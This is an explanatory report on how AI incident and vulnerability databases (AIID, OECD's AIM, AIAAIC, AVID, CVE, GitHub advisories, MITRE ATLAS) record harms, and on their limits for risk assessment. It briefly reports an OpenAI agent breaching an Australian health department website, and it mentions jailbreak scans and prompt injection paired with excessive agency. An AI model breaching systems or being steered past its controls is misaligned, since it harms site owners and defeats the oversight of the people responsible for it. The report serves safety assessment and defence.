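# Using AI incident and vulnerability databases to anticipate risks in deployed systems

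## Incidents, vulnerabilities and risk assessment

AI incident and vulnerability databases are public collections of cases in which AI systems have caused or could cause harm. An incident database records events, such as the arrest of a man after a translation program turned his "good morning" into a threat. A vulnerability database records flaws, such as a coding error that lets an outsider run commands on a company's server, or a measurable gender bias in a language model. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several uses for incident information, including preventing repeats of past harms, spotting new risks and estimating risks for insurance policies.

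Risk assessment draws on all of these uses. An assessor has to judge what harm a new system may do before it has a history of its own, so the obvious evidence to consult is the failures of other systems. How much can an assessor learn from records of past failures about a system that has not been deployed?

### The aviation and software models

Both kinds of database are based on older ones in other industries. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020), the founding paper of the AI Incident Database (AIID), names two precedents.

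The US National Transportation Safety Board keeps an archive of aircraft accidents. Users can search it by place, weather, aircraft type and phase of flight, and the board adds each completed investigation to the case file. Deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, and McGregor credits the archive with part of that fall. The size of that part can't be determined from the figure, because safety systems and training improved over the same decades.

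The other model is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the numbering system for publicly disclosed software flaws. In the 1990s a company might consult several vulnerability databases that had no shared way of naming a flaw. Mann and Christey (1999), in *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities*, proposed a common list to make it easier to share data between them. According to the CVE Program's *History*, the list opened to the public in September 1999 with 321 entries. By December 2024 it had about 260,000. A CVE number is only an identifier, but it lets others link severity scores, patches and research to the same flaw.

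McGregor began work on AIID in late 2018, as he recalls in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), first with the Partnership on AI, a body of companies and civil-society groups, and later through the Responsible AI Collaborative, which runs it now. The founding paper describes a collection of more than 1,000 reports, mostly press and academic documents, in which all reports on the same event share one number. The intended user is someone like an engineer building a self-driving car, who finds the case of a woman in China who was shamed for jaywalking because a camera system detected her picture on the side of a bus, and adds pictures on buses to the car's safety tests.

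Two features of the aviation archive did not carry over to AIID. AIID's files contain whatever somebody published rather than expert investigations. Airlines also know how many miles they flew, but no comparable figure exists for most AI systems. These two gaps cause much of the difficulty in using AI incident data.

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) followed the CVE model more closely. Its volunteers wrote the first version over the 2022 holidays and put it online in January 2023, according to AVID's *2023 in review*. Majumdar announced in *Introducing AVID v0.1* that the database opened with 13 vulnerabilities and 5 reports.

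### What counts as an incident

The most widely used official definition comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm may be to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. Financial loss counts as harm to property.

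In the same paper, an AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. Perset and Aranda classify near misses, which are events that could have led to harm but did not, as hazards.

AIID defines an incident differently, as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system is implicated (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). "Implicated" means, roughly, that the harm would probably not have happened in the same way without the system. The definition is much broader because "alleged" admits claims that no court or regulator has confirmed, and "near harm" admits events in which nobody was hurt.

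A telephone call to Ferrari shows the difference. In July 2024 an executive there heard from someone who sounded like Benedetto Vigna, the chief executive, and who wanted help with an urgent and secret deal. The executive noticed something slightly artificial in the voice and asked about a book that Vigna had recently recommended. The caller had no answer, and the fraud failed. In AIID this is an incident, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 966*. Under the OECD's written definition it is a near miss and therefore a hazard. (One could argue that cloning Vigna's voice already violated his rights, which would make it an incident after all.)

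The OECD does not always apply its definitions consistently. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) collects news reports and classifies them automatically, and the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives the same definitions as Perset and Aranda. The monitor's entry on the Ferrari call, *Ferrari Executive Thwarts Deepfake Scam Attempt* (OECD, 2024), labels it an "AI Incident" because the cloned voice facilitated attempted harm. Three months before that call, scammers cloned the voice of the chief executive of LastPass, a password-manager company, but an employee saw through it. *AI Deepfake Voice Used in Failed Phishing Attack on LastPass Employee* (OECD, 2024) labels this call an "AI Hazard" because the employee averted the harm. An assessor who searched AIM only for incidents would therefore find the Ferrari call but not the LastPass one.

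A near miss can reveal as much about a method of attack as a success does. In the Ferrari call, one well-chosen question prevented a loss. Fortune (2024), in its account of the call, also mentions a multinational company that lost HK$200 million (about $26 million) after scammers fooled its employees in Hong Kong.

AIID includes an averted harm only if something outside the system prevented it. Atherton and McGregor count a near harm if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is behaving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. The rule is sensible, because otherwise every request that a chatbot refused would be a candidate for the database. But it also means that assessors will find many more records of safeguards failing than of safeguards working as designed.

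The word "incident" can also mislead readers from aviation, where it means an event that substantially raises the risk of an "accident", which involves substantial damage or loss of life. A cockpit fire is an incident if the crew puts it out at once, but an accident if it burns them. An aviation incident is therefore close to what the OECD calls a hazard. None of this vocabulary is settled. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, and in June 2026 members of the US Congress introduced a bill, H.R. 9333, that aims to define the full set of terms.

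### Vulnerability and exposure

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that someone could exploit or that could cause failure, whether or not harm has occurred. The databases also differ in how they define this term. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) limit it to technical security weaknesses that someone can exploit to damage "confidentiality, integrity, or availability". Behaviour with no security impact should not get a CVE number. AVID's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* also includes unintentional failures, such as demographic bias in a model or poor-quality training data. AVID can therefore include a biased hiring model that no attacker has touched, while CVE cannot. Majumdar acknowledges in *What's New in AVID* that the field has not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is, so AVID now files all new submissions as reports.

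AIID generally classes an unexploited vulnerability as an "issue", its term for a harm that has not yet occurred or been detected. It becomes an incident when attackers exploit it, or when a real target comes close enough to being harmed.

Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, measured in units such as conversations held, loan applications decided or miles driven. (The "exposures" in CVE's name are security weaknesses.) The harm rate is the number of harmful events divided by exposure. If two chatbots have each caused ten harms, one in a thousand conversations and the other in a million, their harm rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, but a list of incidents would show ten entries for each.

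Even that supposes that every harm reaches the list. The chance that a harm which occurred ends up as a record in a given database is its inclusion probability, and on average

number of records = exposure × harm rate × inclusion probability.

The database supplies the left-hand side of the equation. To work out the harm rate, the assessor also needs some independent information about the other two quantities.

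### The four questions of a risk assessment

The standard account of what a risk assessment must contain is older than any of these databases. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduce it to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The answer is a list of triplets,

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)},

in which sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it would do.

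Kaplan and Garrick object to the common definition of risk as probability times consequence. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million and the certain loss of $1 have the same product, but nobody would manage them the same way. They want to keep the full list of scenarios, with rare disasters and frequent nuisances listed separately.

They also distinguish risk from hazard, which they define as a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it is a great risk in a rowboat but a small one in the liner *Queen Elizabeth*. The difference lies in the safeguards, which are the subject of a fourth question: what would prevent the harm? Haimes (2008) treats this question as the start of risk management, which involves working out what can be done, what the options are and what each would cost.

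### One incident and one vulnerability

Two records, one of an incident and one of a vulnerability, show how unevenly the databases help answer these questions. The incident, number 72 in AIID, is the mistranslation mentioned earlier. According to McGregor, a social network user posted "good morning", automatic translation turned it into "attack them", and the user was then arrested. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes the vulnerability, AVID-2022-V001, as a measured gender bias in bert-base-uncased, a language model that anyone can download and build into a product.

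Both records help show what can go wrong. The incident record describes the harm that resulted. A team testing translation quality would have found wrong words, but it might never have listed "police arrest the user" as a scenario. McGregor's account does not explain why the program produced those particular words, and such gaps are common. For the Ferrari call, the AI Incident Database lists the developers of the deepfake and voice-cloning technology as unknown. The AVID record identifies the model and the flaw, but does not establish whether anyone ever lost a job or a loan because of it.

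An incident is a better guide to the severity of harm than a vulnerability, because it involves a definite consequence, such as an arrest, rather than a measurement, such as a bias score. But recorded incidents may not be typical. McGregor observes that those with the most reports tend to be more damaging, more sensational or both.

Neither record shows how often harm occurs. The arrest is one event among an unknown number of translations. The bias can be measured repeatedly, but tests give the frequency of biased output, which may be far from the frequency of harm in use. Conventional software gives some idea of how wide the gap between flaw and harm can be. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025) cites a study in which observers had seen attackers use only 5% of known vulnerabilities. For 2025, the security firm VulnCheck counted 422 exploited flaws among more than 40,000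 new ones, about 1%, according to CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized*. Both figures are minimums, because they count only observed attacks and attackers have had less time to exploit the newer flaws. They also describe software in general, so they should not be applied directly to AI models. Still, an assessor who expected every published vulnerability to lead to an incident would be wrong most of the time.

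The vulnerability record is more useful for prevention because a team can rerun the measurement on the model it plans to use, change something, and measure again. For the mistranslation, McGregor wrote in 2020 that no technology could rule out such errors and recommended a label telling readers that a machine had translated the text. That is good advice, but a label affects how readers respond to an error and does not prevent it.

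### From past cases to a new system

Kaplan and Garrick distinguish frequency, the measurable result of repeated trials, from probability, a degree of confidence that assessors must rely on when trials are lacking. A system that has not been deployed has no frequency of its own, so the assessor can only take frequencies from other systems, where such data exist, and use them to estimate a probability for the new one.

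How well past incidents help anticipate risks in a new system depends on transferability, the degree to which the conditions behind a past case are also present in the new system. Lessons transfer more easily in aviation because, as McGregor points out, aircraft accidents share a well-defined operating context. AI systems can be used in any context, so a case from a translation service may or may not be relevant to a customer-service agent that also translates.

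Risk assessments also have to account for failures that have not happened yet. Critics of nuclear risk studies complained that the scenarios to worry about were the ones missing from the list. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding an "other" category and giving it a probability, as they would any listed scenario. They note that there is always some evidence for estimating this probability, because nothing in the category has happened yet. Any scenario that had happened would be listed separately. For AI systems, this evidence is weaker than it sounds, because finding no incidents in a database means little if few similar systems have been running or if nobody would have reported the harm.

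## What the public incident databases record

How much an empty search result means depends on how the database collects cases. AIID, AIM and AIAAIC all cover AI harms of every kind and depend heavily on the press, but they turn news into records in different ways. AIM has roughly ten times as many entries as AIID, but the two databases count entries differently, so AIM doesn't necessarily cover ten times as much harm.

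### How a case enters AIID

Anyone can send AIID a report, which may be a news article, a court filing, an academic paper or a social media post. The submitter supplies the text, author and publication date, and can propose a date for the event. A human editor then decides what to do with the report. Atherton and McGregor ask editors to check whether there is a specific event, whether they can identify an AI system, whether that system helped to cause the harm, whether there was harm or a credible near harm, and whether the evidence is good enough to describe the event without speculating.

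These questions exclude much that an assessor might want to know. If a lawyer catches an invented citation in a private draft, editors normally treat it as a product error or an issue. It becomes an incident once the citation reaches a court or a client relies on it. Editors also treat a statistical study as an issue if it finds discrimination without identifying particular decisions. They leave out a chatbot outage, even one that affects thousands of users, unless it had serious effects, such as interrupting emergency care.

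Editors can include an allegation without establishing that it is true, but they must signal doubt. They write "reportedly", "allegedly" or "purportedly" while a claim rests on a press story or a pending lawsuit, and still call the wrongdoing alleged after a settlement in which nobody admits fault. When a court or regulator formally finds a violation, they state it directly. An assessor who copies only the names and categories into a spreadsheet can't tell from it which entries are plaintiffs' claims and which are court findings.

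A small group of people supplies most of AIID's reports. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) counts 5,866 submissions up to spring 2026. Of these, 123 named contributors sent 4,932 (84%), and an unknown number of anonymous contributors sent the rest. Most contributors come across an article about an incident and submit it, though some run keyword searches or translate foreign coverage. AIID's contents therefore depend a lot on what these people read.

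What the database records also depends on what its editors choose to research. It gained 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and at least 15 of them concern Kosovo. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) explains that reports of AI-generated videos around the country's election led the editors to look more closely at the local press and then to search older stories. The resulting entries preserve cases that few people outside Kosovo would have heard of, but Kosovo's share of the new incidents, about a tenth, is not an estimate of its share of AI harms worldwide.

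Incident numbers follow the order of entry, which can differ greatly from the order of events. Incident 1690 was added to the database in September 2026, but it concerns a Kansas police lieutenant arrested in October 2022 for using licence-plate cameras to monitor his estranged wife.

Incident numbers also give a rough idea of the AI Incident Database's size. Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in spring 2026. By 21 September the database's home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, showed an incident numbered 1697. By early December the numbers had reached at least 1783, which the database's *Chatbot developers* page assigns to a teenager's death in Lebanon. The true total is probably slightly lower, because editors retire some numbers when they merge duplicates.

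### What AIID counts as one incident

All reports on the same event share one incident number, so a second newspaper's story, a later lawsuit or a regulator's fine normally goes under the existing incident. The copy of the database used in *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) held 815 incidents and 3,805 reports, or nearly five reports per incident.

The reports often contain facts that the description lacks. In one of Russo and colleagues' examples, an Amazon warehouse robot in New Jersey accidentally punctured a can of bear repellent. AIID's description mentions that 24 workers were hospitalized. The attached reports add that more than 50 needed treatment and one was in critical condition. An assessor who relied on the description alone would underestimate the severity.

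Each incident also counts as one, regardless of how much harm it covers. In Incident 1585, an automated moderation system reportedly banned more than 8,000 Discord users over harmless images. In Incident 1477, scammers used an AI-generated picture of one Florida couple's missing puppy to seek a vet payment from them.

AIID defines a variant as a separate event that involves the same system as a known incident and has similar causes and harms. Editors can record a variant under the existing incident instead of creating a new one, which saves them from indexing every repetition of a common failure. Events that involve different systems get separate incident numbers. For example, delivery robots from two companies reportedly crashed into Chicago bus shelters two days apart in March 2026, and AIID lists the crashes as Incidents 1567 and 1568.

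Editors can also choose to give a variant its own number if merging it would hide a distinct victim, place or official response, and to record both a whole scam campaign and one notable fraud within it. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and found that some kinds of cases are inherently hard to divide into single events. The number of incidents in the AIID therefore depends partly on editorial decisions.

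### An AIID record, field by field

In Incident 1558, the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency bankruptcy motion containing AI-generated errors. Atherton and McGregor use the incident as a running example of what they want in each field.

| Field | Content for Incident 1558 | Editorial rule |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "Sullivan & Cromwell Reportedly Filed Emergency Bankruptcy Motion Containing AI-Generated Legal Errors" | Past tense, with doubt marked where needed |
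| Date | 9 April 2026 | The day of the filing, not of the news story |
| Description | The event, the role of AI, the harm and any important response | One paragraph of about 500 characters |
| Developer | No company unless a source names one | Editors must not guess from the firm's clients or from market share |
| Deployer | Sullivan & Cromwell LLP; law firms | A specific name plus a reusable class |
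| Harmed parties | The bankruptcy court; courts; parties in the case; parties to legal proceedings | The same pairing of specific and general |
| Implicated systems | A class such as AI-assisted legal drafting systems | Add the product if a source identifies it |
| Reports | The source documents | Prefer primary documents and articles without a paywall |

Because the record uses reusable classes, someone assessing a drafting tool for a different firm can look up "law firms" or "AI-assisted legal drafting systems" and find similar cases. But the record has no standard field for the technical cause, the checks that failed to catch the errors, or how many other documents the firm had drafted with AI. Any information on these is in the reports.

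### How AIM turns news into entries

AIM starts from Event Registry, a commercial news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event into clusters. About 1,000 clusters a day have tags related to AI. According to the OECD, one language model (GPT-4o mini) discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one (GPT-4o) sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.

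At that stage the models have processed only a summary of each cluster. They then classify the individual articles, and the cluster takes the most common label. If two of three articles describe a hazard, the entry is labelled a hazard, even if the third describes an actual injury. Another model (o3-mini) writes the title, summary and other fields from three articles in highly ranked outlets. It also compares the new entry with the ten most similar existing ones to determine whether any belong together. The published method includes no human review of individual entries, and the OECD warns that it does not independently verify the news reports.

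An entry from 5 December 2026 in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* shows the result. A scammer in Taiwan used AI-generated photos to ask an 81-year-old man for money, supposedly for a funeral, but bank staff and police intervened before he lost anything. The entry lists:

- **Country:** Chinese Taipei
- **OECD AI principles at stake:** safety; transparency and explainability
- **Industry:** financial and insurance services
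- **Affected stakeholders:** general public
- **Harm type:** economic or property
- **AI system task:** content generation

A machine-written paragraph explains why the case counts as an incident even though the harm "was narrowly averted". Some entries also give the system's level of autonomy and the business function it served.

This would also count as an incident under AIID's rules, because people outside the system prevented the loss. AIID's editors would record scammers as the deployer, "elderly scam victims" as the nearly harmed party and image-generation technology as the system. AIM's listed entries, by contrast, have no separate fields for the developer, the deployer or the product.

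The two databases' records of the attempted fraud at Ferrari differ in the same way. An assessor looking for incidents involving a particular vendor would therefore do better with AIID, but AIM's filters are more convenient for finding incidents in a particular industry and country.

The OECD also plans to accept direct submissions. These would follow its *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025), which sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident. AIM already fills in some of these from the news, including the title, summary, country, industry and affected stakeholders. People involved in an incident could add details that reporters rarely learn, but the submission process was still under development in December 2026.

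### Duplicates and composite narratives in AIM

AIM collects articles about an event for four days, and the OECD acknowledges that it is likely to record later articles as a separate event. This is a serious limitation because harmful events often return to the news when somebody sues, a trial begins or a government responds. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian health department website. An AIM entry dated 10 November, about the government's decision to create an AI regulator, is labelled "AI Incident" because of that breach. An assessor who sorted incidents by date would date the harm five months too late, and might count it twice if AIM also has an entry from June.

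Duplicates can also appear within the four days. On 4 December 2026, AIM listed two entries about the same fall in the price of Bitcoin, which followed fears that AI could break its cryptography. One entry is labelled as economic or property harm and the other has no harm type, so a search by harm type would find only the first.

Other entries are composite narratives, in which a database records a news story about a pattern of incidents as a single event. One AIM entry covers AI-enabled fraud across Brazil, with estimated annual losses of up to 57.8 billion reais. In a count of entries, it has the same weight as the scam in Taiwan, in which nobody lost any money.

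The hazards are classified even more loosely. On 5 December they included a speech by the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, and an investor's warning about human extinction. It's hard to see how either could plausibly lead to an incident. The model seems to have classified the danger each speaker described rather than the event itself.

Mengesha and colleagues measured how much this matters for one type of harm. They searched for US cases from 2024 and 2025 in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. AIM produced 85 matching entries, but only four individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and composite narratives. AIID, which has a tenth as many entries overall, produced 14 matches, of which eight were individual cases. The two searches used different filters, so the comparison is rough.

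Mengesha and colleagues argue that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound on harm, because so much harm goes unreported. That seems right for common harms such as small frauds. The argument is weaker for deaths and other rare events that attract heavy coverage, where duplicates could outnumber unreported cases.

AIM and AIID probably draw on many of the same sources, so finding a case in both is weak confirmation that it happened as described. Both entries may rest on a single newspaper story.

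AIM is growing quickly. It held 14,530 entries in spring 2026 (9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards), about 17,629 in mid-September, according to the OECD, and about 19,660 in early December. The OECD's description of its method gives two growth rates, around 10 entries a day and an average of 30. The higher rate fits the totals better. The OECD showed about 18,935 entries when the newest were dated 10 November, which implies growth of about 29 a day over the next 25 days.

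### AIAAIC

AIAAIC stands for "AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies". The name indicates a broader scope than AIID's, since a controversy need not involve a specific harmful event and an algorithm need not involve machine learning. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj et al., 2026) describes a classification of harms that AIAAIC based on more than 2,000 incidents. The classification concentrates on the people affected, including those who never interacted with the system. This makes it useful for finding harms to bystanders, whom a product team focused mainly on users may overlook.

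AIAAIC's entries are less suited to technical questions. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used 342 of them to test a list of security risks published by OWASP, a software security organisation. It describes the entries as journalistic news summaries about subjects such as algorithmic discrimination and deepfake misuse. Three language models classified these entries along with thousands of security reports, but the researchers could check the precision of the results by hand only for the security reports. Their counts for the kinds of harm AIAAIC records are therefore less certain.

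AIAAIC is also easy to obtain in bulk. A software package called *genai incidents* imports it from a public Google Sheet.

### Labels added by language models

AIID's core fields identify who was involved but have no severity scale or cause categories. The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds both by running AIID's reports through a language-model classifier that the company Arcola AI built and operates.

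For each incident, the classifier assigns three labels for cause: whether a human or an AI was mainly responsible, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after deployment. It also assigns one of seven risk domains, such as misinformation or malicious use, and one of 23 subdomains. Further labels cover the system's purpose and its risk level under the EU's AI Act. MIT's *Incident View* also lists possible causes, but these deserve caution because a model infers them from news articles, which is guesswork if reporters never learned why the system failed.

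MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a classifier to rate the severity of harm in each incident from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) reports that the classifier rates ten types of harm: physical, infrastructure, property, financial, environmental, malicious content, differential treatment, civil rights, democracy and privacy. Each type has separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the available information. That makes 30 ratings per incident, or 44,940 for the 1,498 incidents in the exported data.

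These ratings only rank severity. A 4 is worse than a 2 but not twice as bad, so an average severity has no clear meaning. Unlike AIM, the ten types also have no separate heading for psychological harm, which would matter a great deal for a companion chatbot.

MIT compared the classifier's labels with the consensus of human experts, and reports that the two agree about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. This comparison is sensible because many incidents have no indisputably correct label, but MIT gives no agreement figure and refers to a forthcoming article. The figure matters because if two experts agreed on only 60% of cases, a classifier could match them and still give many incidents a label that most experts would reject.

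Overall agreement can also hide weaknesses in particular labels. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page has a set of these classifications for 988 incidents, of which 958 are labelled "post-deployment". If those labels are correct, a program that always answered "post-deployment" would be right in 97% of cases. An assessor needs to know the accuracy of the particular label in use, and severity is probably much harder to judge than timing.

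MIT acknowledges that errors remain. Its staff have used spot-checks to find misclassifications and improve the tool, and they advise users to treat patterns in the data as indicative and check them by other means. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* explains that the classifier also stores a short justification for each decision. This helps readers spot mistakes, such as a misread article, but a plausible justification doesn't prove that the label is right. It is better to read the reports for the few incidents that matter most to an assessment.

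The version of the labels an assessor uses also matters. The labels within AIID cover 988 incidents, well short of the full collection, so anyone who filters by them will miss many recent cases. In that set, 42% of incidents are intentional, compared with about half in MIT's own tracker. The difference could come from newer incidents, changes to the classifier or both.

Popchanovska and colleagues used language models to classify what companies, courts and others reportedly did after an incident. They started with 9,705 entries from AIID, AIAAIC and AIM, each with one article, and classified 6,893. Their categories could help an assessor find controls that others have tried. However, they warn that a reported response may be only an announcement, and that their data do not show whether any response worked.

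### Choosing a database

Access differs greatly between AIID and AIM. AIID offers a text search called Discover and the other views listed on its *Apps and Summaries* page, and anyone can download the whole database. Mengesha and colleagues found no way to download AIM in bulk, so they combined several downloads from different periods. AIM's site exports up to 100 results at a time, which covers three or four days of unfiltered entries at the current rate. Because editors revise AIID and AIM keeps growing, an assessor should note the date of every search or download.

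| Question | Best starting point | How to search or download |
|---|---|---|
| What happened in a particular case, and which companies were involved? | AIID | Text search; lists of incidents and entities; full download |
| Which AIID incidents were severe, or intentional? | MIT AI Incident Tracker | Online filters for cause, domain and severity; check important labels against AIID's reports |
| What is the press now reporting about AI in a given country or industry? | AIM | Online filters; up to 100 results per download; remove duplicates before counting |
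| Which systems have caused controversy, or harmed people who never used them? | AIAAIC | Public Google Sheet |

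## What the public vulnerability databases record

Incident records rarely explain the technical cause of a failure. Vulnerability records do this better because they usually name the affected product and the type of flaw. But security teams designed most vulnerability databases for errors in program code, which a company can fix with an update, so the databases are poorly suited to recording a chatbot's bad advice. An assessor may therefore find dozens of records about a product and none about how its model behaves toward people.

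### CVE, NVD, GitHub and ATLAS

The same flaw often appears in several databases. A CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation responsible for a defined range of products, assigns the flaw its CVE number. MITRE, the US non-profit that runs the CVE system, handles disputes, according to *FLARE-AI* (2026).

The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards agency NIST, lists every CVE record. Until April 2026, NIST staff aimed to add details such as a severity score and a list of affected products to each record (NIST, 2026). The score follows the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Records also use categories from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of coding and design errors.

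GitHub, a site where developers share code, publishes its own security advisories. Each one lists the affected package and versions, a severity rating, a CWE class and, if there is one, a CVE number. A team can compare the affected packages and versions with those in its product.

The records in these databases don't explain how an attack unfolds. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) makes this point about vulnerability lists in general and recommends combining them with evidence from real incidents. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, provides some of that evidence. Its case studies describe both real attacks and ones that researchers staged, step by step.

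| Database | What a record holds | What it mainly covers |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | Number, short description, affected product | Code flaws with a security impact |
| NVD | The CVE record and, for some flaws, a severity score and product list | The same flaws as CVE |
| GitHub Security Advisories | Package, versions, severity, CWE class, any fix | Code flaws in open-source packages |
| AVID | Description, evidence, affected model or system, risk categories | Code flaws and model behaviour |
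| MITRE ATLAS case studies | Account of an attack, with a label for each technique | Attacks, both real and staged |

### AVID since its 2026 rebuild

AVID used to cover all kinds of machine-learning systems. In early 2026 its maintainers narrowed it to general-purpose AI, which Majumdar divides into downloadable generative models, hosted assistants and programming interfaces, developer tools, and finished applications and agents. The same update added 277 reports. The older entries remain, with a note about their broader scope.

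AVID's database distinguishes between a report, which documents one occurrence with evidence, and a vulnerability, which documents a recurring failure. For example, it lists gender bias in the language model bert-base-uncased as a vulnerability (AVID-2022-V001) and a test that measured this bias with one metric as a report (AVID-2022-R0001).

There are four types of report, in order of increasing quantitative evidence:

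- Issue: a qualitative finding from one example or a handful.
- Advisory: a qualitative finding from multiple incidents.
- Measurement: a quantitative result with data and a metric.
- Detection: a measurement that a threshold or statistical test marks as critical.

This order ranks records by evidence rather than severity. AVID files CVE records as advisories, so a flaw that lets an outsider take over a server ranks below a routine test for rude model output.

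AVID's 39 vulnerability records all have numbers from 2022 or 2023. Its maintainers have stopped adding new ones because the field has no agreed definition of an AI vulnerability. That is reasonable, but it means assessors now have to decide which reports describe the same underlying weakness.

Some older AVID records are copies of cases from other databases. The arrest over a mistranslated "good morning" is AVID-2022-V004, and the warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear repellent is AVID-2023-V018. Both are also AIID incidents, so their presence in AVID isn't independent confirmation. Other entries, such as a hijacked camera that fooled a facial recognition system, match ATLAS case studies.

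AVID's *Taxonomy Library* sorts failures into its own categories of security, ethics and performance, and links them to six stages of development, from understanding the business problem to deployment. Users can also apply other schemes, including CVSS scores and ATLAS techniques, to the same records.

### What AVID's totals count

By 17 March 2026 AVID listed 707 reports with 2026 numbers. Their titles show where they came from:

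| Type of entry | Reports |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of six models with a program called garak | 511 |
| CVE records | 93 |
| Entries from scans for jailbreaks, which get a model to produce content its developer meant to block | 66 |
| Other | 37 |

Garak runs a fixed set of tests and AVID stores each one as a separate report, so five of the six models with garak entries have exactly 88 each, including Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The sixth, from the French company Mistral, has 71. These counts don't measure how many flaws a model has, so the lower count is no evidence that the Mistral model is safer. The list names each test but not its result, so an assessor must open the entry to learn how the model did.

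The CVE entries are similarly uneven. At least 33 of the 93 concern one program, the AI agent OpenClaw, because AVID imported the records of a project that tracks that agent's flaws. Nearly all the others seem to come from a single security digest, and 30 of these are dated 20 March 2025. A plot of AVID's reports over time would spike on that day because a batch of entries was published, not because AI software had suddenly become worse.

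The jailbreak entries came from scans by one programme, 0DIN. If AVID's maintainers had connected a different programme, or run garak on ten more models, the totals would be quite different. AVID is useful for finding types of failure and tests worth repeating, but its counts can't be used to judge how common a failure is or which model fails most.

### A study of 295 GitHub advisories

GitHub's advisories give a more systematic picture of the software around language models. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) searched advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026 for vendors, model families, popular tools and general terms such as "llm". They found 295 advisories affecting 133 packages.

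They then read each package's documentation. Of the 295 advisories, 226 affected packages whose main purpose was to run or coordinate language models. Another 34 affected packages that often support such systems, such as databases for document search. The remaining 35 affected packages with no real connection to language models, so about one in eight keyword matches was a false positive.

Most of the flaws were familiar types. The most common CWE class was code injection (24 advisories), in which a program runs an outsider's text as code. Command injection and unsafe loading of stored data followed, with 22 each. All three long predate language models, and Shifat and colleagues found no new class of coding weakness specific to these models. About two thirds of the advisories were rated high or critical in severity, and about four in five already had a fix.

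New weakness classes are absent partly because whoever writes an advisory picks its class from the existing CWE list, which consists mostly of conventional errors. A new kind of failure would tend to be filed under the closest existing class.

To see what that list might hide, Shifat and colleagues randomly sampled 100 of the 260 advisories with some connection to language models. Two of the researchers independently labelled each advisory using the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, which lists risks by how a system becomes exposed rather than by which line of code is wrong. Thirty-seven advisories received multiple labels.

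The two annotators agreed well. Before they discussed their differences, Cohen's kappa was 0.76, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Gwet's AC1, another measure of agreement, was 0.95.

| OWASP risk | Share of the 100 advisories |
|---|---|
| Supply chain: compromised models, data, tools or dependencies | 44% |
| Excessive agency: a model with too much autonomy or too many permissions | 20% |
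| Prompt injection: input that manipulates a model beyond its intended controls | 18% |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 17% |
| Unbounded consumption of resources | 17% |
| Improper handling of the model's output | 12% |
| Poisoning of data or models | 7% |
| Weaknesses in document search | 1% |
| Leaked system prompts | 0% |
| Misinformation | 0% |

The supply-chain share would probably be lower in a sample of finished products. GitHub's advisories concern packages that other developers build into their products, so almost any of them could count as a supply-chain risk. The gap between excessive agency and prompt injection is too small to mean anything in a sample of 100.

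The count of zero for misinformation is more revealing, since false answers are among the best-known failures of language models. Shifat and colleagues suggest it may reflect what people report rather than what happens. That is surely right, because a package maintainer can't issue an advisory and a new version each time a model gets a fact wrong.

The combinations of labels may be the most useful finding for system designers. Prompt injection appeared with excessive agency in 10 advisories and with improper output handling in 10, and the two sets overlap. In such cases an ordinary coding error becomes dangerous because the model can pass hostile input to a powerful tool, but the CWE class records only the coding error.

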